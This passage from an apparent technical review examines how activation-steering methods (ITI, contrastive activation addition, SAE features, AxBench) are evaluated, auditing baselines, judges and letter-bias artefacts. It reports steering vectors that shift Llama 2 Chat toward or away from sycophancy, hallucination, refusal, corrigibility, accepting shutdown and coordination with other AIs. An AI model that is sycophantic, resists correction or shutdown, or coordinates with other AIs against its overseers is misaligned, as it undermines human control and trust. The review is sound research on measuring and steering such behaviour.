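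*Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* tested whether the gains from steering and prompting add up, using a newer steering method that outperformed ITI. On the base model Llama-7B, adding few-shot prompting to steering raised the score from 31% to 45%. On Llama 2 Chat 13B, it made almost no difference, and the score was about 61% with or without it. Pres and colleagues also re-tested ITI, alongside CAA, the subject of the next section.

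### Audit items

| Audit item | Inference-Time Intervention | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered baseline | Yes, for all three models | Yes, for both models |
| Prompting baseline | LLaMA only, where prompting won | Described as ineffective, without a score |
| Control direction | Random direction on LLaMA, with a much smaller disturbance | None in the TruthfulQA comparison |
| Grading method | Two fine-tuned GPT-3 judges, plus answer probabilities | Answer probabilities |
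| Check of the judge against people | Blind check on steered and unsteered LLaMA answers, no agreement rate | Not needed |
| Exact model | LLaMA-7B (base), Alpaca and Vicuna (chat) | Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B |
| Off-target cost | Worse prediction of web text on all three models, higher MMLU score on LLaMA | More than three times the computation for the contrast vector, no ability scores for it |

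## Contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 Chat

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) became a standard steering method after Panickssery and colleagues tested it on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, Meta's 2023 chat model. They reported that it adds to the effects of system prompts and fine-tuning and barely reduces general ability. The 2024 conference version names the first author as Nina Rimsky, so later papers cite the work under either name.

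Later tests only partly support these claims. CAA usually shifts the average multiple-choice score in the intended direction, but it has the opposite effect on about a third of individual questions. Multiple-choice results also predict free-text results poorly. The sycophancy vector works only in free text, and the refusal vector works only on multiple choice.

### The original results

Panickssery and colleagues built each vector from 290 to 1,000 two-option questions, recording the activations at the answer letter. One question on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, asks the model to consent to or refuse a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers expected activations at the letter to work because a model tends to justify an answer it has given. After a sycophantic choice, for example, Llama 2 gave reasons for agreeing with the user. To steer the model,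 they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

The table gives the paper's results for the 13B model at a steering strength of 1, with 50 test questions per behaviour. Each score is the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Steered | System prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
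| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward (taking a reward now over a larger one later) | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The survival instinct row is easy to misread because a high score means the model accepts being switched off. The system prompt for that row describes the model as "happy to be turned off or destroyed".

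Steering raised six of the seven scores but lowered sycophancy by 0.03, although Panickssery and colleagues write that CAA consistently steered every behaviour on multiple choice. With 50 questions, that fall could be noise, but on the 7B model the same vector lowered sycophancy from 0.69 to 0.62. Panickssery and colleagues also chose the steering layer by trying every layer on the test questions, which inflates the gains. The bias is probably small, since neighbouring layers gave similar results and nearly the same layer was best for every behaviour.

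The comparison with prompting gives better evidence that steering adds to the effect of a system prompt than that it beats one. Using the vector with the system prompt scored higher than the prompt alone in five of seven cases. Using the vector instead of the prompt scored higher in four cases and lower in three, with an average of 0.68 against 0.66. That lead comes from the hallucination case, where the system prompt told the model "You hallucinate a lot" and had almost no effect. Without that case, prompting leads by 0.68 to 0.66.

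Steering did better at suppressing behaviours. Subtracting the vector gave a lower score than a system prompt asking for the opposite behaviour in five of seven cases. These included hallucination (0.42 against 0.47) and sycophancy (0.56 against 0.60), both of which developers usually want to reduce. The margins are small for a test of 50 questions.

Panickssery and colleagues tried several prompts and concede that they might have found better ones with more effort. They argue that this makes CAA more reliable, because it needs no manual search for a prompt. But CAA needs hundreds of paired questions and a search over layers and strengths, so it isn't clear that CAA takes less work than prompting.

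"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" compares steering with fine-tuning the 7B model on the same multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4 to grade free-text answers from 0 to 10. Fine-tuning alone scored higher than steering alone on five of the seven behaviours. On corrigibility, the unsteered model scored 2.82, the steered model 4.70 and the fine-tuned model 6.49. Steering a fine-tuned model pushed the score further in both directions for three behaviours. The training settings were not tuned, and the paper says that better ones would probably reduce the added effect of CAA.

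Sycophancy was one of the two behaviours on which steering beat fine-tuning, scoring 1.26 against 0.00. Panickssery and colleagues explain this by saying that fine-tuning failed to carry over from multiple choice to free text. But according to their appendix, the model fine-tuned for sycophancy chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the multiple-choice test questions. That is worse than guessing, so a simpler explanation is that the model had not learned the behaviour.

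"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" also reports that adding a vector increased the target behaviour and subtracting it decreased the behaviour in all seven categories, as rated by GPT-4. At strength 1, the free-text scores for the ordinary 7B model don't show this. Refusal scored 4.60 with the vector subtracted, 4.62 unsteered and 4.62 with the vector added. Both adding and subtracting the vector raised the score for coordination with other AIs. Larger strengths could separate the scores better, but both GPT-4 and human readers found that text quality fell as the strength increased.

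Panickssery and colleagues checked a sample of GPT-4's grades by hand and found that the grades matched their own well. They don't report the sample size or a rate of agreement.

### Questions that move the wrong way

Steering can raise the average score and still backfire on many questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked for such questions in 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the intended and the opposing answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the seven gaps. The slope is positive if steering works on that question and negative if it pushes the model away from the intended answer.

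Every dataset contained some questions with a negative slope, meaning that steering moved the answer the wrong way. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also move about half of the answers the wrong way, so the direction of the effect on those datasets was close to chance. The questions for myopic reward, one of the original seven behaviours, split into two clusters that responded differently to steering.

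*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding the vector at strength 1 shifted Llama 2 7B Chat the wrong way on about a third of the test questions across 36 of these datasets. The share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. A shift in the wrong direction may not change the chosen answer, so steering probably made a smaller share of answers worse.

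In the datasets with few reversals, the question pairs produced activation differences that pointed in similar directions, so the average represented most of them well. The average represented few of the differences in datasets where they pointed in many directions. A researcher can check how similar the directions are before steering. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the same work, Braun (2025) concludes that a single added vector is too simple to capture some behaviours.

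Part of the variation comes from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues made the matching answer A in half of the training questions and B in the other half, so that the average would not favour a letter. Even so, many vectors worked much better when the matching answer had a particular letter. One corrigibility vector worked better when that letter was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when it was A. In datasets with yes-or-no answers, most vectors worked better when the matching answer was "Yes". Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for a letter wouldn't remove this bias either, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer.

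Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes, such as when an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour is added. Steering usually worked well under the new prompt on the datasets where it had worked well under the original, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer tended to be better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though this relationship was weak. This is awkward for CAA because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

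These results are compatible with the original paper's average gains, but they show that an average gain doesn't guarantee steering will help on any given question. Both studies used only multiple-choice questions, so neither shows how often steering backfires in free text.

### Likelihoods of open-ended replies

Pres and colleagues tested CAA on open-ended prompts without a judge. They took 50 prompts per behaviour from the original paper, and GPT-4 wrote two replies to each, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They then computed how likely Llama 2 7B Chat was to produce each reply, with and without the vector, which they applied at the original layer with a strength of 2. An effective vector should make the replies that show the behaviour more likely and the opposing ones less likely.

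The main score covers the quarter of matching replies that were least likely under the unsteered model and the quarter of opposing replies that were most likely. These are the replies on which that model tended least towards the behaviour. The numbers below are changes in log-likelihood, rescaled so that behaviours can be compared.

| Vector | Rise in matching replies | Fall in opposing replies |
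|---|---|---|
| ITI, for truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, hallucination vector subtracted | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, myopia | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| CAA, sycophancy | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ITI worked as intended and separated true replies from false ones better than CAA did. The corrigibility and myopia vectors made both matching and opposing replies less likely, but the likelihood of opposing replies fell further, so the model's relative preference still moved slightly towards the behaviour. For corrigibility, this gain disappeared when the score covered three quarters of the replies instead of one quarter, because the likelihood of matching replies then fell slightly further than that of opposing ones.

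The sycophancy row measures whether the sycophancy vector makes the model less truthful, not whether it makes the model agree with its user. Panickssery and colleagues had suspected that a more sycophantic model would be less truthful, and found a small effect of this kind on TruthfulQA. Pres and colleagues therefore tested the vector on the true and false replies, and found almost no effect.

The study gives two examples of how the format of a test can change its result. In the first, a system prompt told the model never to let its user change it, and Pres and colleagues added the corrigibility vector. When asked to authorise a more formal tone, the model chose "Yes" from two lettered options, but without the options it answered that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. In the second, a model steered towards myopia appeared to fail because it wrote that it would wait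 a year for a better car. At the word where it stated its choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random draw could have produced the myopic answer. Without the vector, none of the ten most likely words was myopic.

Pres and colleagues conclude that CAA performs worse than previously reported. Their numbers are suggestive but have no error bars, and GPT-4 wrote the replies, so Llama 2 might rarely write anything like them. Any disturbance that makes a model less fluent could also lower the likelihood of both kinds of reply, and they did not test how much of the fall a random vector would cause.

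### Reassigning the letters

If a vector works on lettered answers but not in open text, it may be partly pushing the model towards a letter. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* by keeping a vector fixed while changing which letter stands for which answer.

Their main test used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They tested four chat models newer than Llama 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2.

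Gao and colleagues first built three vectors from training questions in which A always stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. To get the vector from taboo to expected, they subtracted the average activations for taboo situations from those for expected ones, recorded just before the model answers. They made the vectors from taboo to normal and from normal to expected in the same way. The taboo-to-expected vector should push the model towards "expected", but because C always stood for expected, the vector would raise the same score by pushing the model towards the letter C.

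They then kept the vector, layer, position and strength fixed and assigned the three letters to the three labels in all six ways. When A stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, the vector should raise A relative to B if it encodes the labels' meaning, but should still raise C relative to A if it encodes the letters.

For each assignment, they measured a letter effect and a meaning effect. The letter effect is the shift towards the letter that the target label had when they built the vector. The meaning effect is the shift towards the letter that the target label has in the assignment being tested. Each is the change in the gap between two log-likelihoods, minus the average effect of five random vectors of the same length.

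| Labels for A / B / C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

With the original letters, the vectors multiplied the odds of the target letter over the other letter by about 100, which would look like excellent control in an ordinary evaluation. After the letters changed, the letter effect stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the meaning effect ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The highest meaning effect comes from the assignment that leaves taboo at A, where the letters and meanings still partly coincide.

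Each letter also had a fixed place in the list of options, so the vectors might have been pushing towards a row rather than a letter. Gao and colleagues varied the order of the rows and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. The letter effect exceeded the row effect in all four models. It carried over weakly to the other symbols, so a push towards C became a smaller push towards Z or 3. In this larger test, Llama, Mistral and Gemma still followed the letters more than the meaning, but Qwen followed the meaning more.

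The unsteered models labelled only 47% to 51% of the NormBank situations correctly, when guessing would score 33%. A model that doesn't understand the labels can hardly be steered by their meaning. But the letter effect was still the larger one on the pairs of situations that a model labelled correctly under all six assignments, so poor understanding of the labels doesn't explain the result.

### Which part of the vector moves the letters

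Gao and colleagues next looked for the part of the vector that produces the letter effect. For a set of training prompts, they computed which small changes to the activations would most increase the model's preference for one letter over another. Between 4 and 16 directions, depending on the model, captured more than 90% of this sensitivity. They then split the steering vector v into two parts:

v = v∥ + v⊥

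v∥ is the part of v that lies within those few directions, and v⊥ is the rest. On average, v∥ had 15.4% of v's squared length (about 39% of its length). Adding v∥ alone kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while adding v⊥ alone kept 1.0%. Random vectors within the same few directions disturbed the answers almost as much as v∥ did but produced hardly any letter effect, so the result depends on where v∥ points within that small space.

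Removing v∥ left v⊥, which had a smaller meaning effect than the full vector, so the removal didn't isolate a vector for the meaning. A vector of the same length as v, built only to push the model between letters, had almost twice the letter effect of CAA (0.42 against 0.22 on a probability scale). A researcher who tested only with the original letters could mistake such a vector for a better way to control social judgments.

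The letter effect also depends on where in the text the activations are recorded. When Gao and colleagues recorded them at the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, the letter effect fell by 98.3%. But the meaning effect was tiny as well, so early activations weren't a working alternative.

Mixing the letters while building the vector helped more. Gao and colleagues averaged the vectors from all six letter assignments and rescaled the result to the original length. Every model shifted towards following the meaning, and only Mistral still followed the letters slightly more. The gain under the original letters dropped from 4.62 to 1.26, while the gain on answers written out as words rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Much of the original gain had therefore come from the letters.

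### Where the letter effect is weaker

The letter effect is not universal. It appeared with an ITI-style method on NormBank in three models. The fourth, Llama 3.1, was excluded because the method produced no gain even with the original letters. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the letters also had a larger effect than the meaning on average, but Qwen's answers followed the meaning under every reassignment.

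On Social Chemistry 101, where the model labels an action as bad, ok or good, the average result was the opposite. The meaning effect was positive and larger than the letter effect under all five reassignments. This may be partly because that test used earlier layers for three of the four models. On NormBank itself, vectors applied halfway through the models followed the meaning slightly more than the letters, while vectors applied at later layers followed the letters more. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the choice of layer may not fully explain the difference.

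The original CAA vectors don't seem to have this problem. Gao and colleagues ran the published hallucination and refusal vectors on Llama 2 Chat and swapped A and B in the test questions. The effect on the intended answer was 0.94 to 1.10 times as large as before. If the vectors had encoded a letter, the effect would have disappeared or reversed. The result probably differs from NormBank because the published training questions don't always give the matching answer the same letter, and because Panickssery and colleagues steered the 7B model at layer 13 of 32, before the depth at which the letter effect emerged on NormBank. The test therefore shows a serious flaw in vectors built with fixed letters and applied late in a model, but it doesn't show that the original multiple-choice gains came from the letters.

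### Free-text replication

Gao and colleagues also repeated the free-text experiment with the published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy. They generated 918 replies from the 7B and 13B models at strengths of −2, 0 and 2. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash graded every reply from 0 to 10, and the final score was the median of the three grades.

On average over the two models, the hallucination vector raised the hallucination score by 1.60 points (95% interval 0.84 to 2.44), and the sycophancy vector raised the sycophancy score by 1.11 points (0.57 to 1.75). The refusal score changed by −0.13 points, and its interval includes zero (−0.54 to 0.18). The results differed greatly between the two models, which the averages don't show. In the table, the multiple-choice column gives changes in a log-likelihood gap and the free-text column gives changes in the judges'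 score, so only the signs are comparable.

| Vector | Model | Multiple choice | Free text (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

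The free-text results support the claim about sycophancy but undermine the one about refusal. Someone who had tested the vectors only on multiple-choice questions would have dropped the sycophancy vector and kept the refusal vector. The hallucination vector clearly worked only on the 13B model and the sycophancy vector only on the 7B model, so each of the two positive results rests mainly on one model.

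The original paper's results already supported both conclusions. In GPT-4's grades of the 7B model, sycophancy rose from 0.58 to 1.26 and refusal did not change. Grades from three newer judges, which were better validated against human judgments, support the same conclusions.

The failure on refusal may partly be a ceiling effect. The refusal prompts are requests that a chat model is supposed to decline, such as requests for help hiding plagiarism, and a model that already refuses can't refuse much more. GPT-5.1's grades changed by an average of 0.00 with an interval of zero width, as would happen if it gave each reply the same grade with and without steering. Prompts that the model normally answers would be a fairer test. For sycophancy, the disagreement between the two formats may come partly from the questions, because Panickssery and colleagues wrote new open-ended questions instead of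 removing the options from the old ones.

The check on the judges is much stronger than the original paper's. Two people graded 180 replies without knowing the model, the steering strength or the judges' scores, and one of the researchers, also blinded, settled the 17 cases where they differed by three points or more. The judges' scores correlated with the final human scores at 0.927, about as closely as the two people agreed with each other (0.930). The sample included steered replies, so the check covers the text where a judge artifact would appear.

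A steering claim depends on differences between scores, so agreement on those differences matters more than agreement on the scores themselves. Gao and colleagues compared the judges' estimates of 12 steering effects with human estimates, one for each combination of model, behaviour and non-zero strength. The estimates correlated at 0.887 and had the same sign for 10 of the 12 effects. A judge artifact is therefore unlikely to explain the increases in hallucination and sycophancy. However, the replication reports no free-text scores for a random vector, so it can't show how much of either increase a random vector of the same size would cause.

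Results on newer models are also mixed. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested CAA on a set of models including Llama 3.1. In free text, the sycophancy score was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 unsteered and 2.77 with the vector added. The refusal score fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when the vector was subtracted, but it also fell slightly, to 2.51, when the vector was added. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 in both directions, which suggests that disturbing the activations in itself made the models less accurate.

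Those averages leave out some of the worst failures. Before grading, the study removed 12 of 288 sets of matched replies because at least one reply in each set did not finish within 4,096 tokens. All 12 sets came from Llama 3.1. A multiple-choice test can't reveal this kind of failure because the model only has to produce a letter.

Researchers still use the multiple-choice test for new methods. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) reports gains of about 9 to 11 percentage points over ordinary vector addition on corrigibility, hallucination and myopic reward, measured by the probability of the matching answer on 50 test questions per behaviour. It improves on the original procedure by choosing the settings on separate questions. But the hallucination vector produced a large multiple-choice gain on Llama 2 7B Chat without a clear change in free text, so multiple-choice gains don't establish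 that a new method controls what a model writes.

### Audit items

| Audit item | Panickssery and colleagues | Gao and colleagues, free-text replication |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered baseline | Yes, for multiple choice and free text | Yes, on the same prompts |
| Prompting baseline | System prompts, on the 13B model and multiple choice only | None |
| Control direction | None reported | None reported for free text |
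| Grading method | Answer probabilities, and GPT-4 for free text | Median of three model judges |
| Check of the judge against people | Inspection of a sample, no agreement rate | 180 steered and unsteered replies, correlation 0.927 |
| Exact model | Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B | Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B |
| Off-target cost | Score on a two-option version of MMLU between 0.57 and 0.65, against 0.63 unsteered, and worse text at high strengths | Not measured |

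## AxBench and the comparison with prompting

Panickssery and colleagues compared steering with a system prompt on seven behaviours and found that the two performed nearly equally well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on hundreds of concepts, and prompting did much better. SAEs, which many researchers had hoped would supply ready-made steering vectors, scored far lower. Later work has raised the SAE scores by choosing features more carefully. At least one newer steering method now scores above prompting on this kind of test, though the simplest ways of building a vector still score below it.

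### What Wu and colleagues compared

The concepts in AxBench are short labels describing SAE features. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote the labels, which the website Neuronpedia publishes for many of the features. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2: layers 10 and 20 of the 2B model, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Each method then had to make the model include the concept in its replies to ordinary user requests from AlpacaEval. If the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, a good reply answers the request and also mentions the bridge.

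Methods that learn from examples received 144 for each concept. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the 72 positive examples by answering instructions in a way that included the concept. The 72 negative examples were Gemma's answers to separately sampled instructions, and AxBench reused them for every concept to save money. The two sets therefore differ in author as well as concept, so a difference-of-means vector also points from Gemma's style towards GPT-4o-mini's.

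For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for each concept telling Gemma to include the concept in its response, and AxBench placed the instruction before the user's request.

The scores below run from 0 to 2.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (small trained edits to activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
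| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | Not run | Not run | 0.676 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to weights) | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |

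Prompting's lead over the trained methods comes from the results on the larger model. On the 2B model, LoReFT scored about the same as prompting. On the 9B model, prompting's score was about half again as high as on the 2B model, while LoReFT's barely changed. This would fit with the larger model being better at following instructions.

Whether steering lost to fine-tuning on AxBench depends partly on what counts as steering. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with the fine-tuning baselines, although it changes activations rather than the model's weights. If LoReFT counted as steering, steering would rank second, behind prompting.

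In the same paper, Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which uses a single direction trained to make the positive examples more likely and to recognise the concept at the same time. It scored more than twice as high as the usual difference of means.

Wu and colleagues chose steering strengths fairly carefully. For each concept, they generated replies to ten requests at every candidate strength, picked the strength that scored best on five of the requests, and reported its score on the other five. This split keeps the choice of the best strength from inflating the reported score. But five replies per strength is little evidence to choose on, so some vectors probably ran at a poor strength. Prompting didn't carry this risk because it had no strength to set.

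### From three grades to one score

GPT-4o-mini also graded the replies. It gave each one 0, 1 or 2 for how well the reply includes the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A reply with grades of 2, 1 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, below its ordinary average of 1.33. If any grade is 0, the score is 0, so a fluent, helpful reply that never mentions the concept gets the same score as gibberish.

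Because the grades are whole numbers, the only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The averages in the table therefore mostly reflect how often a reply avoided a zero. The average of 0.165 for steering with SAE features means that at least 83.5% of those replies scored 0, compared with at least 10.6% for prompting, which averaged 0.894.

A high score doesn't mean the reply was good. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reuses the AxBench grading prompts and prints them in full. The instruction prompt has the judge check only whether the reply is on the same topic as the request and ignore how informative it is, so an incorrect answer can get full marks if it is on topic.

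### What an unsteered row would show

Wu and colleagues' result tables contain no unsteered row. The unsteered average would be low, because a good answer without the concept gets grades of 0, 2 and 2 and scores 0. It probably wouldn't be exactly zero, because some concepts turn up in ordinary answers by chance, and a judge may see a trace of a vaguely worded one. Such an answer, graded 1, 2 and 2, scores 1.5. If 11% of unsteered answers scored 1.5 and the rest scored 0, the unsteered average would be 0.165, the same as the SAE average.

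Subtracting the unsteered model's score would not change the ranking, since every method at a given site starts from the same unsteered model. Prompting's relative advantage would look larger, because the subtraction removes a bigger share of a small score than of a large one. Without a row for the unsteered model, though, readers can't tell whether the SAE features had any effect.

A rerun in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* suggests that SAE features did slightly better than no steering. It used the same judge as AxBench and layer 20 of both models, but reported gains over the unsteered model. On 50 text concepts, SAE features gained 0.07 on the 2B model and 0.08 on the 9B model. A control vector, computed as a difference of means after dividing the training examples at random, changed the scores by −0.01 and 0.03. Subtracting these gains from the AxBench scores won't recover the missing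 unsteered baseline, because the training data and prompts were different. Prompting gained 0.84 on the 2B model in the rerun, which is more than its total AxBench score at the same layer, so the subtraction would give a negative baseline.

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and prompts and also graded the results. It might favour text that presents a concept the way it would, and SAE features are the only vectors in the table that can be obtained without text it wrote. In the rerun, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the examples and prompts, and GPT-4o-mini only graded. Prompting still beat SAE features and the difference of means by a wide margin, so GPT-4o-mini's overlapping roles are unlikely to explain the original result.

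### What the human check licenses

The March 2025 version of the AxBench paper does not compare the judge's ratings with human ratings. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* describes such a comparison by Wu and colleagues, in which five people each rated 30 steered replies produced by six methods on the 9B model at layer 20. The human ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other and 0.58 with the judge's.

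This evidence supports using GPT-4o-mini in place of one human rater, but it is weaker evidence that any one rater is reliable. At a correlation of 0.57, two people's ratings share only about a third of their variance, so a single grade is not very informative. AxBench can tolerate this because it averages about 2,500 graded replies for each method at each site, and random errors largely cancel. The gap between prompting and SAE features is too large for this kind of noise to explain, but the gap of 0.008 between the two ways of choosing an SAE feature is too small to interpret.

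Averaging doesn't remove a systematic error, and the check was too small to find one. Thirty replies spread evenly over six methods would be five per method, far too few to show whether the judge grades one method more harshly than another. A correlation also doesn't measure a constant difference in strictness. If the judge gave every reply one point less than people did, the correlation would be the same, but many scores of one would become zero, and the harmonic mean would then give those replies an overall score of zero. Strict grading would lower the score of a method that expresses the concept faintly much more than that of one that states it outright.

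There are some signs that the judge is strict. In a small trial reported in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), Danish bachelor students tended to rate some aspects of the replies more generously than GPT-4o-mini did. Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear evidence that the judge was biased towards particular methods, but they did find several replies that matched or nearly matched the concept but received a concept grade of 0. They suggest adding graded examples to the judge's prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared the same judge with one human rater on 50 replies, half of them from AxBench, and found agreement of about 0.70, again with a measure that ignores constant differences between the two.

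The finding that prompting beats the simple vectors still holds, but the size of the gap depends partly on the scoring rule.

### Choosing better SAE features

Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal on behalf of SAEs. They argue that AxBench steered with features whose labels were often wrong, so they replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users had tagged each post by topic. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted the tag when that share exceeded a threshold. A feature matched a tag well if it was active in most posts with the tag and in few without it.

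They then discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output. To filter the features, they used a score from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who had argued in 2025 that SAEs steer well if one selects the right features. They kept the 50 best of the remaining pairs.

They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 by holding the chosen feature at a fixed activation, and chose each feature's strength by cross-validation on 20 requests. On several forums, the AxBench score came close to the LoRA score reported by Wu and colleagues. Prompting still scored higher. The result held at layer 17, which they had not used to tune the method.

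Their most useful experiment was a control that put 100 randomly chosen features, with their original Neuronpedia labels, through the same steering and grading. The scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the new way of steering and the more careful choice of strength don't explain the improvement. Features picked by their pipeline also steered better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the pipeline finds better features as well as better names for them. Dropping Arad and colleagues' score made only a modest difference.

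The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs more than it appears to. LoRA's score comes from the original AxBench concepts, while the SAE features were steering towards Stack Exchange tags. The tags seem to be easier targets, because prompting also scored higher on them than on the Neuronpedia labels. LoRA might have scored higher on them too, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not train it on the tags. LoRA was also the weaker of the two trained baselines that Wu and colleagues ran on the 9B model, scoring 0.60 at layer 20 against 0.78 for LoReFT.

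The two evaluations also differ more fundamentally in how they choose concepts. AxBench fixes the concept and requires a vector for it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which the SAE had a good feature. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, which the AxBench average could hide, but it offers little reassurance to someone who needs a particular concept that isn't among the best 50 pairs.

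The selected features and prompting scored nearly the same on the concept grade, so most of the remaining gap between them must come from steered replies losing points on fluency or on addressing the request. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as "controlled damage". They expect steering to be more useful for checking what a feature represents than in a product.

### Training better vectors

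Other researchers have used the AxBench task but trained the intervention instead of looking for a ready-made direction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* includes several of these methods in its rerun. RePS learns a direction from preferences between replies, HyperSteer trains a second network that produces a vector from a description of the concept, and A-PSR, from *Steer Like the LLM*, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt at every layer. The table gives gains in the overall score on 50 text concepts.

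| Method | Gain on Gemma-2-2B | Gain on Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| Prompting, with a prompt written for each concept | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Prompting, with one fixed sentence | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| SAE feature | 0.07 | 0.08 |

A-PSR beat prompting on both models, but its training uses the same prompts it is compared against, which makes the comparison odd. It also edits all layers, and the version that edits only one layer fell behind prompting, with gains of 0.32 and 0.93. The steering strengths came from a sweep over the evaluation prompts, which gives adjustable methods a small advantage. In a separate test with 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, prompting was ahead again, at 0.79 against 0.63 on the 2B model and 1.06 against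 0.91 on the 9B model. The overall score also leaves out most kinds of harm. When the study counts a wider range of side effects, no steering method improves on prompting without doing more harm.

The difference of means got a fairer test here than in AxBench. DeepSeek wrote both responses in each training pair to the same instruction, so the vector did not include a difference between two authors. Its gain was still only about a quarter to a third of the gain from prompting.

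### Prompting on other tasks

AxBench tests whether a method can make a model mention a given concept, which is easy to request in a prompt. Prompting's lead could be smaller on tasks where the desired behaviour is harder to describe.

*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used a task from psychology in which a model judges how similar things are, and tested ways of steering the model to judge by either size or kind. Prompting did best, both at getting the model to use the intended basis and at matching human judgments. Because the standard was people's own choices, a quirk of GPT-4o-mini's grading can't explain prompting's advantage here.

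Prompting also works well in languages other than English. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* repeated its AxBench-style test with requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept 100% of its English gain on the 2B model and 95% on the 9B model. The difference of means kept 46% and 88%, respectively, and HyperSteer kept 57% and 76%. A-PSR came close to prompting, with 92% and 96%. For most methods, the concept still appeared about as often as in English, but the replies followed the request less closely.

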